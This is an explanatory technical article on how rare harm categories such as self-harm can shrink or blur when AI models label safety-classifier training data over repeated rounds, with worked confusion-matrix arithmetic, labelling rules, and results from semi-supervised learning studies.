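# Majority-category drift when AI labels its own safety training data

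## What majority-category drift is and how it would show

Majority-category drift is a possible fault in AI safety training data in which the share or recall of rare kinds of harm falls over repeated rounds of labelling by AI models, because examples of the rare kinds receive the labels of common ones. (Recall is the fraction of a category's true items that get its label.) It is a concern because developers now train safety classifiers, which judge whether a text is harmful and often what kind of harm it contains, on labels assigned by other models. If a labelling model often mistakes prompts about self-harm for something else, a classifier trained on its labels will learn from fewer self-harm examples than the data contain. If that classifier then labels the data for its successor, the loss could grow. It could also stay the same size or reverse, depending on how often other prompts are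 mislabelled as self-harm.

### The labelling pipeline

Developers start with a list of harm categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists nine for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models (classifiers that screen the prompts going into a chatbot and the responses coming out): violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive falsehoods, copyright violation, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. Developers then gather unlabelled material, which can be single prompts or pairs of responses to the same prompt. For pairs, the label records which response is better. A person, a language model, or an earlier version of the classifier labels the material. Training a new model on the labelled data completes one round, and the new model may do the labelling in the next.

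da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, ran a single round of this kind from end to end. They took roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets and had Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, mark each one as safe or place it in one of seven harm categories. At 3.4 prompts a second the job took just under eight hours. They then trained much smaller models to reproduce those labels. About 68% of the prompts came out as safe, and self-harm, the scarcest harm, had only about 1,300. The small models did not go on to label anything, so the experiment bears on the first round and no further.

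The Qwen Team assigned each item the category that several Qwen models chose most often, then used models trained on one half of the data to revise the labels of the other half. The team also used the finished guard model as a feedback signal for training a chatbot, so classification errors could affect the chatbot too.

A model can also influence its successor without labelling anything. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues at the security company Sangfor, 2026) describes six rounds of updates to a guard model in live use. The deployed version judges which new examples are hard, and so shapes the next training set, but the labels come from the step that generates the examples, and a separate check confirms them. A loop like this can skew the mix of examples a model sees, but it does not relabel self-harm examples as fraud.

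### Why AI does the labelling

The most obvious reason to use language models for labelling is price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared crowdworkers with language models at labelling hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The human labels cost 8.3 cents each ($416 for 5,000 comments), while those from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent each ($28 for nearly 26,000). The lower price makes it possible to label much more content. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system processes over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

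The other reason is that reading this material can harm people. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied 166 content moderators at international contractors and a US sample of 45 people that included a comparison group of data labellers and technical-support staff. About 26% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In clinical interviews, the US moderators had markedly more severe post-traumatic symptoms than the comparison group. Stress, coping habits and negative patterns of thought also predicted the symptoms, so exposure is only part of the cause. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 data labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, also reported post-traumatic stress and substance dependency.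 But the texts that people most need protection from include those on self-harm, where examples can be few and each wrong label removes a larger fraction of them.

### One round with 1,000 prompts

An invented example gives the measures their meaning. Of 1,000 unsafe prompts, 900 concern fraud and 100 concern self-harm. The labeller marks 30% of the self-harm prompts as fraud and 1% of the fraud prompts as self-harm. A confusion matrix, which sets the true category of each item against the label it received, holds the whole outcome:

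| True category | Labelled fraud | Labelled self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 921 | 79 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the fraction of all labels that are right, is 96.1%, even though self-harm recall is only 70 out of 100 and the category appears about a fifth smaller than it is. Precision is the fraction of prompts labeled self-harm that actually belong in that category, which is 70 of 79, or 88.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls it down. It is 78.2% for self-harm and 97.9% for fraud.

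Macro-F1 is the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, here 88.0%, and each category counts equally however few items it has. A labeller that marked everything as fraud would still be 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 47.4%, because its F1 for self-harm would be zero. With a dozen categories, though, a classifier can stop using one of them without changing the average much. Only the confusion matrix shows which categories those items were given instead.

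If the second error rate rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, 45 fraud prompts rather than 9 receive the self-harm label, and the self-harm total becomes 115. Recall is still 70%. The number of minority-category labels has grown, but precision has fallen to 60.9%.

### When a category shrinks

A category shrinks when it loses more items to mislabeling than it gains. Suppose a dataset has 100 self-harm prompts and 900 fraud prompts, and the AI labels 30% of the self-harm prompts as fraud. Self-harm loses 30 prompts, and it gains 30 back if the AI labels 3.3% of the fraud prompts as self-harm. At a lower rate the self-harm category shrinks, and at a higher rate it grows.

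In general, let *s* be the category's true share of the data, *r* the labeller's recall, and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the fraction of all other items that wrongly receive the label. Then:

labelled share = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the classical relationship for any two-way judgement by a language model, and inverting it lets a hand-labelled sample correct the count. The category shrinks when (1 − *r*) × *s* is greater than *f* × (1 − *s*). Dobi and colleagues solve for the share at which the two flows balance, which is *f* / (1 − *r* + *f*). Self-harm has a 10% share, so it loses labels in the first version of the example, where the balance point is 3.2%, and gains them in the second, where it is 14.3%.

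Contrary to the usual worry, a rarer category is more likely to swell when the error rates are fixed. At the first version's rates, a harm that made up 2% of the prompts would receive 2.4% of the labels, because so many other items could be mislabelled as that harm. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a violation occurs in 0.1% of content. With a false-positive rate of only 0.1% and recall of 90%, the measured figure is 90% too high. They therefore tune their instructions to the labeller mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum. That is sensible for counting violations, but once *f* is near zero, so few items are wrongly added to the category that every missed item is a net loss.

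This arithmetic is weakest where it assumes the two rates are fixed, because a category's rarity can change them. A classifier trained on very few self-harm examples may rarely apply the label, which lowers both its recall and its false-positive rate.

AI labellers drift away from the majority category as well as towards it. Hakimi and colleagues had two language models label the same 25,974 comments under different instructions and settings. The share marked as hostile to immigrants, the minority class throughout, ranged from 21.8% to 32.0%. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.2 when it answered separate questions about topic and tone. A single overall question raised its share to 30.2%, but crowdworkers confirmed only about half of those positive labels. The highest figure came from Qwen3.5, which answered the same two questions with its reasoning switched off. The share therefore depended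 on the model as well as the wording of the question. In *Beyond Binary Moderation*, a 2025 study of sexist comments on the software site GitHub, the best classifier recognised 37 of 40 anti-LGBTQ+ comments but also put 15 cases of sexual harassment in that category, so it used the label at least 52 times when only 40 comments belonged there.

The common category that absorbs rare harms may also be a benign one. The same GitHub classifier marked 16 cases of sexual objectification as neutral, which was by far the largest class. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that its model mislabeled harmful texts as benign more often than as a different harm, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they tested, including Llama Guard 3. This error is worse than the one in the fraud example, because a self-harm prompt labeled as fraud still counts as unsafe, while one labeled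 as safe trains the next model to let it through.

Labeling errors are harder to notice when two categories exchange similar numbers of items, because each category's share stays about the same. Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026), in *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, trained a classifier to sort harmful Arabic prompts into seven categories and published its confusion matrix for 2,405 test items. Of these, 389 concerned self-harm. From the precision and recall they report, the classifier gave that label to about 387 prompts, but it missed about 39 true cases and wrongly included about 37 others. Most of these errors were exchanges with harm to others, with 27 prompts mislabeled in one direction and 28 in the other. Both categories involve weapons and injury, and they differ mainly in who gets hurt. Category size explains little of this. Hate speech, the smallest category in the training data,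 had an F1 of 0.923, while harm to others, with more than three times as many test items, had the lowest F1, 0.815.

Over several rounds, a balance like that could hide a steady decline in recall from a developer who tracks only category shares. In the 1,000-prompt example, if the model mislabels 30 self-harm prompts and labels 30 fraud prompts as self-harm in one round, then does the same with 50 of each in the next, the self-harm count stays at 100 both times while recall drops from 70% to 50%.

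### One-time bias, compounding bias and weak learning

A single confusion matrix can show a labelling bias, but drift also requires the error to accumulate. If the same labeller, with the same error rates, works through a fresh batch of 1,000 prompts every month, it produces 79 self-harm labels every month. The training data are wrong by the same amount each time, so the error does not grow. da Cruz Filho and colleagues found a bias of this kind in Llama Guard 3, which applied the sensitive-information category too rarely to a synthetic dataset made up entirely of personal data. They could add the missing label to all 1,711 rows because they knew in advance what the rows contained.

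The error compounds only if the model trained on the 79 labels misses more than 30% of self-harm prompts when it labels new data. Whether it does depends partly on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) illustrates this with a dataset that has twice as many nurses as doctors, where nothing in the images distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels every new image as a nurse, and the imbalance grows. A model that assigns "nurse" at random to two thirds of the images keeps the original proportions in every round, though it gets many individual images wrong. The example is theoretical, and harmful prompts usually contain far more information about their category than those images do.

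Repeatedly training a model on its own labels can even improve it. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports an experiment on classifiers that monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour. A model labelled a dataset after reasoning about each item, trained on those labels to answer immediately, and then repeated the cycle. It improved with each of five iterations and came close to a model trained on the true labels, probably because its reasoned labels were better than its quick answers and so it could learn from them in each round. This counts against the idea that training on its own labels must make a classifier worse, though a rising overall score does not rule out a loss in one small category, as the 96.1% accuracy above shows.

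Weak learning from few examples produces the same symptom, low recall on a rare harm, even when the labels are sound. da Cruz Filho and colleagues isolated this effect by training one of their small models twice on identical labels, once with errors on rare categories weighted more heavily and once with all errors weighted equally. Self-harm F1 was 0.573 with the extra weight and 0.196 without it. Each setting had only one run, on the cheapest neural network they tried, but the gap is well beyond the noise they estimated, and the labeller can't have caused it because both runs used the same labels. The unweighted model defaulted to "safe" for harmful and harmless prompts alike. If it had then labelled the next batch of data, it would have underused the self-harm label, and the next model would have learned from those errors.

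## How choosing one label per item removes minority categories

A classifier normally gives each category a probability, and a separate step then uses those probabilities to choose the label that goes into the training set. That step can remove a minority category even when every probability is correct.

### The top-choice rule

The simplest labeling method gives each item its most likely category. Suppose 100 prompts ask how life insurers investigate a suspicious death. Sixty come from people planning fraud and 40 from people considering suicide, and their wording doesn't show which are which. A well-calibrated classifier, meaning one whose probabilities match the true frequencies, rates each prompt 60% likely to be fraud and 40% likely to be self-harm. Fraud is always the most likely category, so all 100 prompts get the fraud label and none get the self-harm label.

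The rule gets 60 of the 100 labels right, and no other rule based only on the wording has higher expected accuracy. A developer who judges labels by accuracy therefore has good reason to keep it.

The rule can also favour a minority category. If 60 of the 100 prompts concerned suicide, all 100 would get the self-harm label, and the category would gain 40 prompts. Rare categories lose more often than they gain because a label's probability depends partly on how common its category is. In a dataset with nine fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt, wording that is equally typical of both leaves the odds at nine to one for fraud. A prompt gets the self-harm label only if its wording is more than nine times as typical of self-harm as of fraud. Explicit requests for methods of suicide easily meet that threshold, but oblique ones often don't, so they are the most likely to disappear from the category.

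### Random draws and soft labels

A labeller could instead draw each label at random in proportion to the probabilities, as in the example of the nurses and doctors. A language model does something similar when it samples words at a temperature of one, whereas at a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely word. On the 100 insurance prompts, random draws produce about 40 self-harm labels, which matches the true number. But on average only 16 of them go to prompts that are actually about self-harm, and the other 24 go to fraud prompts. About 52 of the 100 labels are correct, compared with 60 under the top-choice rule.

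A soft label avoids the draw by storing the probabilities themselves. The next model then trains on "60% fraud, 40% self-harm", usually with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the label. If *p* is the new model's probability of fraud, the loss on each insurance prompt is:

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

If the label keeps the old model's 60% probability of fraud, the training loss is lowest when the new model also gives fraud a probability of *p* = 0.6. With a hard fraud label, the loss is just −ln *p*, which keeps falling until *p* reaches 1. This trains the new model to be certain of fraud, and later rounds can't recover the other 40% because the label no longer records it.

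Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) point out in *The Rich Get Richer* that the loss on a soft label equals the average loss over labels drawn at random with the same probabilities. Soft labels and random draws therefore train the new model the same way on average, but the draws add noise. If 40 self-harm labels are expected, the draws could easily produce 35 or 45, and a difference of that size matters more in a category with few examples.

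Neither soft labels nor random draws help if the probabilities are wrong. If a classifier gives self-harm 10% when the true figure is 40%, both methods pass that error on to the new model. The benefit is also lost once someone applies the top-choice rule to the new model's output, because an item rated 60% fraud is then always labeled fraud. Many training methods produce a weaker form of this effect by "sharpening" soft labels, which raises the larger probabilities and lowers the smaller ones. For example, squaring 60% and 40% and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 69% and 31%.

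### Majority votes

Developers often combine several labellers and keep the category that most of them choose. Suppose five labellers judge an insurance prompt independently, and each chooses self-harm with probability 0.4. Self-harm wins if at least three of them choose it:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

The vote therefore produces a self-harm label about 32% of the time, although each labeller chooses self-harm 40% of the time. With three labellers the figure is 35%, with eleven it is 25%, and with 101 it is about 2%. As the number of independent labellers grows, the vote behaves less like a random draw and more like the top-choice rule.

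In the table, the 100 insurance prompts are part of a set of 1,000, of which 900 concern fraud and 100 concern self-harm. The figures are based on the assumption that the labellers get the 900 prompts outside the insurance group right.

| Rule | Self-harm labels | Self-harm recall | Self-harm precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 60 | 60% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Vote of five independent labellers | 92 | 73% | 79% | 95.4% |
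| Random draw | 100 | 76% | 76% | 95.2% |

Accuracy barely distinguishes the three rules, and it ranks them in the opposite order from recall.

Voting helps on clearer prompts. If each of the five labellers recognises a self-harm prompt with probability 0.7, the vote gets it right 84% of the time. Voting therefore raises recall on prompts that most labellers understand and lowers it on prompts that most misread, so the net effect on a category depends on how many prompts of each kind it contains.

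These figures assume that the labellers err independently, and labellers that share training data or instructions probably don't. A majority vote corrects a mistake only when most of the labellers avoid it, so shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. Five copies of a model that always agree are no more accurate than one, and their vote is right 70% of the time on the clearer prompts. If the five share a single answer on half of the prompts and judge the rest independently, the vote is right about 77% of the time. Correlation also reduces the loss on the insurance prompts, where the half-correlated group chooses self-harm 36% of the time.

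Correlated errors also make agreement misleading. If five models all read a coded phrase for suicide as ordinary slang, their unanimous vote looks like strong evidence but reflects one shared misreading. The Qwen models whose votes set the labels for Qwen3Guard belong to one family, so they probably share some errors. Recording a three-to-two vote as a soft label of 60% and 40% keeps the minority view in the data, but when labellers' errors are correlated, the splits will suggest more certainty than is justified.

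### Confidence thresholds

Another common step is to discard the model's low-confidence labels. This comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled items and many unlabelled ones, and labels the unlabelled ones itself. The worry about majority-category drift also comes largely from this field, where most experiments use photographs.

A standard method is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, designed for image classifiers. At each training step the model sees a batch of labelled images and, in most of their experiments, seven times as many unlabelled ones. It predicts a category for a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, which the program may have flipped or shifted. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.95, the likeliest category becomes a hard pseudo-label. The model then trains to give that label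 to a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The loss on the unlabelled images is:

*ℓ*ᵤ = (1 / *μB*) × Σ 𝟙(max *q* ≥ *τ*) × H(*q̂*, *p*)

The sum runs over the *μB* unlabelled images in the batch. For each image, *q* holds the predicted probabilities for the lightly altered copy, *q̂* is the top choice, and *p* holds the predictions for the distorted copy. H is the cross-entropy loss. The indicator 𝟙 equals one when the highest probability in *q* reaches the threshold *τ* and zero otherwise, so an image below the threshold contributes nothing. FixMatch adds this term, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the ordinary loss on the labelled images. The model labels images and learns from them at every step, so each step is in effect a very small round.

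The method works well on balanced data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten equal classes, Sohn and colleagues reached about 95% accuracy with only 250 labelled images, compared with about 61% for a model trained on the labelled images alone. They then varied the threshold on one set of 250 labels. At 0.25, every unlabelled image passed by the end of training, and 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. At 0.95, 98% passed and 3.5% were wrong, and at 0.99, 92% passed and 2.1% were wrong. The 0.95 threshold gave the lowest test error, 4.8%. Replacing hard labels with sharpened soft ones while keeping the threshold didn't improve accuracy. These results explain why hard labels and high thresholds became popular, but they are all overall figures for balanced classes, so they can't show whether the method reduces accuracy on rare categories.

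A threshold of 0.95 requires odds of at least 19 to one. With nine fraud prompts for every self-harm prompt, as before, a fraud label passes if the wording is at least 2.1 times as typical of fraud as of self-harm, while a self-harm label passes only if the wording is at least 171 times as typical of self-harm as of fraud. Suppose 90% of the 900 fraud prompts and 30% of the 100 self-harm prompts pass, all with correct labels. The training set then holds 810 fraud prompts and 30 self-harm prompts, so self-harm has fallen from 10% of the data to 3.6%. An audit of the accepted labels would miss this loss because it would not include the discarded prompts.

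Timing could make this worse. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, when the model's confidence is still low for most images. If the predictions that do pass come mainly from common categories, the model trains more on those categories and becomes more confident about them first. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of growing bias as a general problem for pseudo-labelling on imbalanced data.

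One option is to set a lower threshold for rare categories. The FlexMatch method lowers the threshold for categories in which the model is less confident, and Adsh adjusts thresholds so that a similar proportion of each category's labels passes. Li and colleagues object that low confidence is mainly a sign of low recall, whereas a threshold should depend on precision. If a model rarely uses the self-harm label but is nearly always right when it does, a lower threshold safely adds examples. If half of its self-harm labels are wrong, a lower threshold fills the category with other material, so the threshold should be raised instead. Telling these cases apart requires some items with trusted labels.

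### Skewed labels from balanced images

Pseudo-labels can be lopsided even when no category is rare. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, ran FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with four labelled images per class and an equal number of unlabelled images in each class. The model still favoured some classes over others throughout training, most strongly near the start. It also tended to mistake certain classes for certain others, such as ships for planes.

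They found the same thing in CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". They applied CLIP to the 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. One class received more than 3,500 images, about three times its true number. Raising the confidence threshold for keeping a label made the imbalance worse, and at 0.95 more than 60 classes received no images.

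Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute most of the skew to similarity between classes. They averaged CLIP's internal representations of the images in each class and measured how close each average was to the others. The ten classes that CLIP predicted least often usually had very similar neighbours, unlike most of the ten it predicted most often. The explanation is plausible, though the comparison is only a correlation and covers a small sample, 20 of 1,000 classes. It would also fit the Arabic prompts that Fetouh and colleagues classified, where a category's resemblance to others mattered more than its size, so a harm category that closely resembles another may need protection even when it has plenty of examples.

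The skew reduced accuracy. CLIP alone classified 59.6% of ImageNet test images correctly, but a model that started from CLIP's confident labels and continued with FixMatch reached only 55.7%. Wang, Wu and colleagues then added a two-part correction, which raised accuracy to 68.3%. One part tracks the average probability the model gives each class and lowers the scores of classes it overuses, and the other changes the training loss. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the score adjustment alone accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy from 86.1% to 93.3%. This is good evidence that the imbalance itself caused much of the lost accuracy. High thresholds still helped with the correction in place. In one comparison on ImageNet, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 gave 67.7%, while a threshold of 0.2 gave 55.9%.

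CLIP is probably the closest parallel in this research to a language model that labels prompts from written definitions. Both have broad prior training and need no labelled examples of the categories. The ImageNet result suggests that such a labeller could underuse some harm categories from the start, although ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many more near-duplicates than a typical list of harms.

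### When the rare class becomes common

A stricter test is whether a model can detect that a category that was rare in its labelled data is common in its unlabelled data. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran this test on FixMatch in *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier*, while developing a remedy called L2AC. Their labelled images came from CIFAR-10, with 1,500 in the largest class and 15 in the smallest. They tried three sets of unlabelled images: one with the same imbalance, one with classes of equal size, and one with the imbalance reversed, so that the class with the fewest labelled images had the most unlabelled ones. The test set always had classes of equal size.

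They reported two averages of recall across the ten classes. The ordinary average, like macro-F1, can hide a failure in a single class. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten recalls, drops sharply when one class fails. If nine classes have a recall of 80% and one has 1%, the ordinary average is 72% and the geometric mean is 52%. The results below are averages over three runs.

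| Unlabelled images | Average recall | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| Same imbalance as the labelled images | 71.5% | 66.8% |
| Equal classes | 68.9% | 42.8% |
| Reversed imbalance | 65.5% | 26.0% |

FixMatch raised average recall in all three cases. But with equal or reversed classes, the geometric mean of recall fell below that of a model trained without the unlabelled images, which means recall was very low for some classes. Wang, Jia and colleagues also plotted the recall of each class in a related experiment, where the labelled images were imbalanced but the full training set was balanced. For the two rarest labelled classes, FixMatch had lower recall than a model trained on the labelled images alone.

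Confusion matrices of the pseudo-labels show that, in the reversed test, FixMatch gave most images from the two rarest labelled classes the labels of the two most common ones. Those two rare classes made up nearly two thirds of the unlabelled images, according to the formula the researchers used to set class sizes. The model had learned from its labelled examples which classes were common, and the many unlabelled images of the rare classes led to more wrong labels instead of correcting it.

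L2AC, trained on the same images in the reversed test, reached an average recall of 82.2% and a geometric mean of 81.7%. The photographs therefore contained enough information to identify the rare classes, but FixMatch failed to use it. The insurance prompts, by contrast, contained too little information for anyone to separate the two groups. Soft labels would have helped little with the photographs, because they would have recorded the model's mistaken confidence in the common classes.

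Results from another method, MixMatch, support this. MixMatch averages its predictions over several altered copies of an image, sharpens the result into a soft label, and applies no threshold. In the same experiments it did worse than FixMatch on all three sets of unlabelled images. On the set with equal class sizes, its average recall was 41.5%, compared with 58.8% for training on the labelled images alone, and its geometric mean was 12.0%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold, but it shows that dropping the threshold and keeping some uncertainty in the labels isn't enough to protect rare classes.

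Wang, Jia and colleagues kept the same imbalance in the labelled and unlabelled sets and varied the labelled share of the images from 1% to 30%. Over that range, FixMatch's geometric mean rose from 16.5% to 74.3%, and its average recall rose from 54.9% to 76.5%. The extra trusted labels therefore mostly helped the classes that had been failing.

Plain FixMatch still has this weakness. In *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and found that it overestimated the largest class and underestimated several of the smallest. They propose their own remedy, adding to earlier ones such as DARP and CReST.

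If guard models behave in the same way, the reversed test points to a problem for safety work. A developer might train a classifier while prompts about a new kind of fraud are rare, then use it to label traffic after the fraud has spread. The labels could hide much of the increase when the developer most needs to see it. This is an inference from results on photographs, and a labeller that can work from a written definition of the fraud may do much better than a small image classifier with 15 examples.

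### Which groups gain from a model's own labels

Zhu and colleagues asked how the benefits of semi-supervised learning are spread across groups, and their tests include the one set of safety data among these studies. Their measure, the benefit ratio, compares three models: a baseline trained on the small labelled set, a semi-supervised model that also uses the unlabelled data, and an ideal model trained with true labels for everything. For any group of items:

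benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

If a group's accuracy is 60% with the baseline, 84% after semi-supervised learning and 90% with true labels, its benefit ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. A ratio of zero means that the unlabelled data did not change the group's accuracy, and a negative ratio means that the data lowered it.

They measured this for several semi-supervised methods on photographs and text, including Yahoo! Answers questions and news articles. Groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, even when all groups were the same size. In one run on CIFAR-10 with 25 labelled images per class, accuracy on cars kept improving while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the classes had only 12 labelled images each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

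Their explanation is that a model gives better pseudo-labels to the groups it already handles well. They support it with an upper bound on a group's error after semi-supervised learning, which is the sum of three terms:

- the baseline model's error on the group, multiplied by the unlabelled share of the data
- the probability that a label drawn from the pseudo-label's probabilities differs from the likeliest one
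- a statistical term that shrinks as the number of independent examples grows

Unlabelled data reduce the last term but introduce the first, so a group does worse when the harm from its wrong labels exceeds the benefit of its extra examples. Sharpening the labels removes the middle term, which also helps explain why top-choice labels appeal to people trying to reduce overall error. The bound assumes ideal conditions, in which the model trains once on the labelled data and once more on its own labels, and every example is independent. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

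The safety data came from Jigsaw Toxicity, a collection of online comments that people have marked as toxic or non-toxic. Zhu and colleagues grouped the comments by that label and by the race of the people mentioned, so the groups are social groups rather than kinds of harm. With 400 labelled comments in their natural proportions, five of the eight groups had benefit ratios between 22% and 29%. The other three had negative ratios: toxic comments that mention white people (−10%), non-toxic comments that mention Black people (−8%) and non-toxic comments that mention Latino people (−14%). This means the model missed more abuse in the first of these groups and marked more harmless comments as toxic in the other two.

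When the researchers balanced the groups in both the labelled and the unlabelled data, one ratio was still negative. When they also used 800 labelled comments, all eight ratios were positive, ranging from 4% to 25%. They report the spread across groups, not across repeated runs, so some of the smaller negative ratios could be noise. The task also had only two labels, so it could show uneven gains between groups of comments but not a rare kind of harm disappearing into a common one.

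## Retraining a model on its own labels

A labelling bias compounds when each new model adds errors to the ones it learned from its predecessor. The bias stops growing when the majority category gains as many mislabelled prompts as it loses, or when fresh human labels correct errors as fast as the models add them. The 1,000 prompts from the earlier example, 900 about fraud and 100 about self-harm, can show both outcomes.

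### The 1,000 prompts over many rounds

In the first round, the labeller gave the self-harm label to 70% of the self-harm prompts and 1% of the fraud prompts, or 79 prompts in all. Suppose a new model trains on those labels as if they were true, then labels the prompts again with the same error rates relative to what it learned. It keeps the self-harm label on 70% of the 79 prompts and adds it to 1% of the other 921:

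0.7 × 79 + 0.01 × 921 = 64.5

The next round gives 54.5, and the count keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps. If *L* is the current number of self-harm labels among *N* prompts, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the next round's number is:

*rL* + *f*(*N* − *L*)

The count stops changing when this equals *L*, which happens at a fixed point:

*L* = *fN* / (1 − *r* + *f*) = 10 / 0.31 = 32.3

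The category's share converges to the 3.2% balance point from the single-round arithmetic, whatever its starting size. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by *r* − *f*, here 0.69, so the distance roughly halves every two rounds. A category that started with only 10 labels would climb to 32.

If a model's errors depend only on the previous label, and not on what the prompt is really about, self-harm recall falls from 70% to 49%, then 35%, and eventually settles at 3.2%. By then, fraud prompts get the self-harm label at the same 3.2% rate, so a prompt's label no longer depends on its topic. Of the 32 remaining self-harm labels, about 3 are on self-harm prompts and 29 are on fraud prompts.

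Now suppose people correctly label a random share *h* of each round's training data, and the previous model labels the rest. With *S* true self-harm prompts, the number of self-harm labels in the training data settles at:

(*hS* + (1 − *h*)*fN*) / (1 − (1 − *h*)(*r* − *f*))

The table shows the self-harm labels in each round's training data, and the recall of those labels once the count has settled.

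| Source of the labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles near | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 79 | 64.5 | 54.5 | 32 | 3% |
| 20% human | 83.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.5 | 46% |
| 50% human | 89.5 | 85.9 | 84.6 | 84 | 77% |
| All from the previous model, 5% reverse error | 115 | 124.8 | 131.1 | 143 | 14% |

Even 20% human labels make a large difference, because without them nothing ties the labels to the content of the prompts. In the last row, where the model adds the self-harm label to 5% of the other prompts, the self-harm category grows by 43% while its recall falls to 14%.

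### Where the assumption fails

Real models probably don't repeat the same error rates in every round. If the first labeller always mistakes the same oblique prompts for fraud, a new model with enough examples can learn that mistake and reproduce it exactly. The count then stays at 79, and the bias is large but doesn't compound.

Retraining can remove random errors. Suppose the first labeller missed 30% of the self-harm prompts at random, so about 70% of any group of similar self-harm prompts still have the right label. A model that learns this pattern and chooses the more likely category will label the whole group as self-harm, which raises recall.

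The self-harm category settled at 32 examples only because the model kept mislabeling fraud prompts as self-harm. As self-harm examples become rarer, however, recall and the false-positive rate may both fall with each round, and with fewer false positives the count could keep shrinking. With no false positives, it would go from 100 to 70, 49 and 34, and drop below one in the thirteenth round.

The example also replaces every training label in each round. Many developers instead add new data to the old data, which slows the drift because the original labels remain in the training set.

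### A limit on how far bias can grow

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto analysed this more common arrangement without assuming fixed error rates. In their procedure, the first model trains on *n*₀ human-labelled examples. Each later round adds *m* new human-labelled examples and *k* new examples labelled by the latest model. A new model then trains from scratch on everything collected so far. The new inputs always come from the same source, so any drift must come from the labels.

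They track bias with a statistic φ (phi), which can be any number computed from an input and its label. If φ is 1 for a self-harm label and 0 for any other, its average is the share of items labelled self-harm.

The central concept is consistent calibration. A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ (delta), if its models roughly preserve the average of φ in their training data:

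|E[*Q*φ − *Q̂*(*f*)φ]| ≤ δ

*Q* is the distribution underlying a labelled dataset, and *Q*φ is the average of φ under its labels. *f* now stands for a model trained on *n* examples from *Q*, and *Q̂*(*f*)φ is the average of φ after that model has relabelled the inputs. E averages over the randomness in sampling and training. The condition must hold for every labelling of the inputs, because later models train on labels that earlier ones have distorted. The condition concerns only proportions, so a model can meet it while mislabelling many items if the errors cancel out.

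If the training method meets this condition, and its calibration error doesn't grow as the dataset grows, the following bound holds in every round *t*:

|E[*P*₀φ − *P̂*₀(*f*ₜ)φ]| ≤ ((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × δ

*P*₀ is the original human-labelled distribution and *f*ₜ is the model from round *t*. The left side is the expected gap between the true share of a category and the share the model assigns it. On the right, δ is the calibration error at the initial dataset size. The multiplier is 5 with 80% model labels and 2 with 50%. With no human labels, *m* is zero and the formula gives no upper bound.

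The multiplier comes from a balance between new model labels and new human labels. Let *b* be the gap between the true share and the share in the training data. Each round, the *k* model labels can widen the gap by an amount proportional to *k*δ, while the *m* human labels narrow it by an amount proportional to *mb*. These effects cancel when *b* = *k*δ/*m*. The model trained on that data can add another δ, for a total of (*m* + *k*)δ/*m*.

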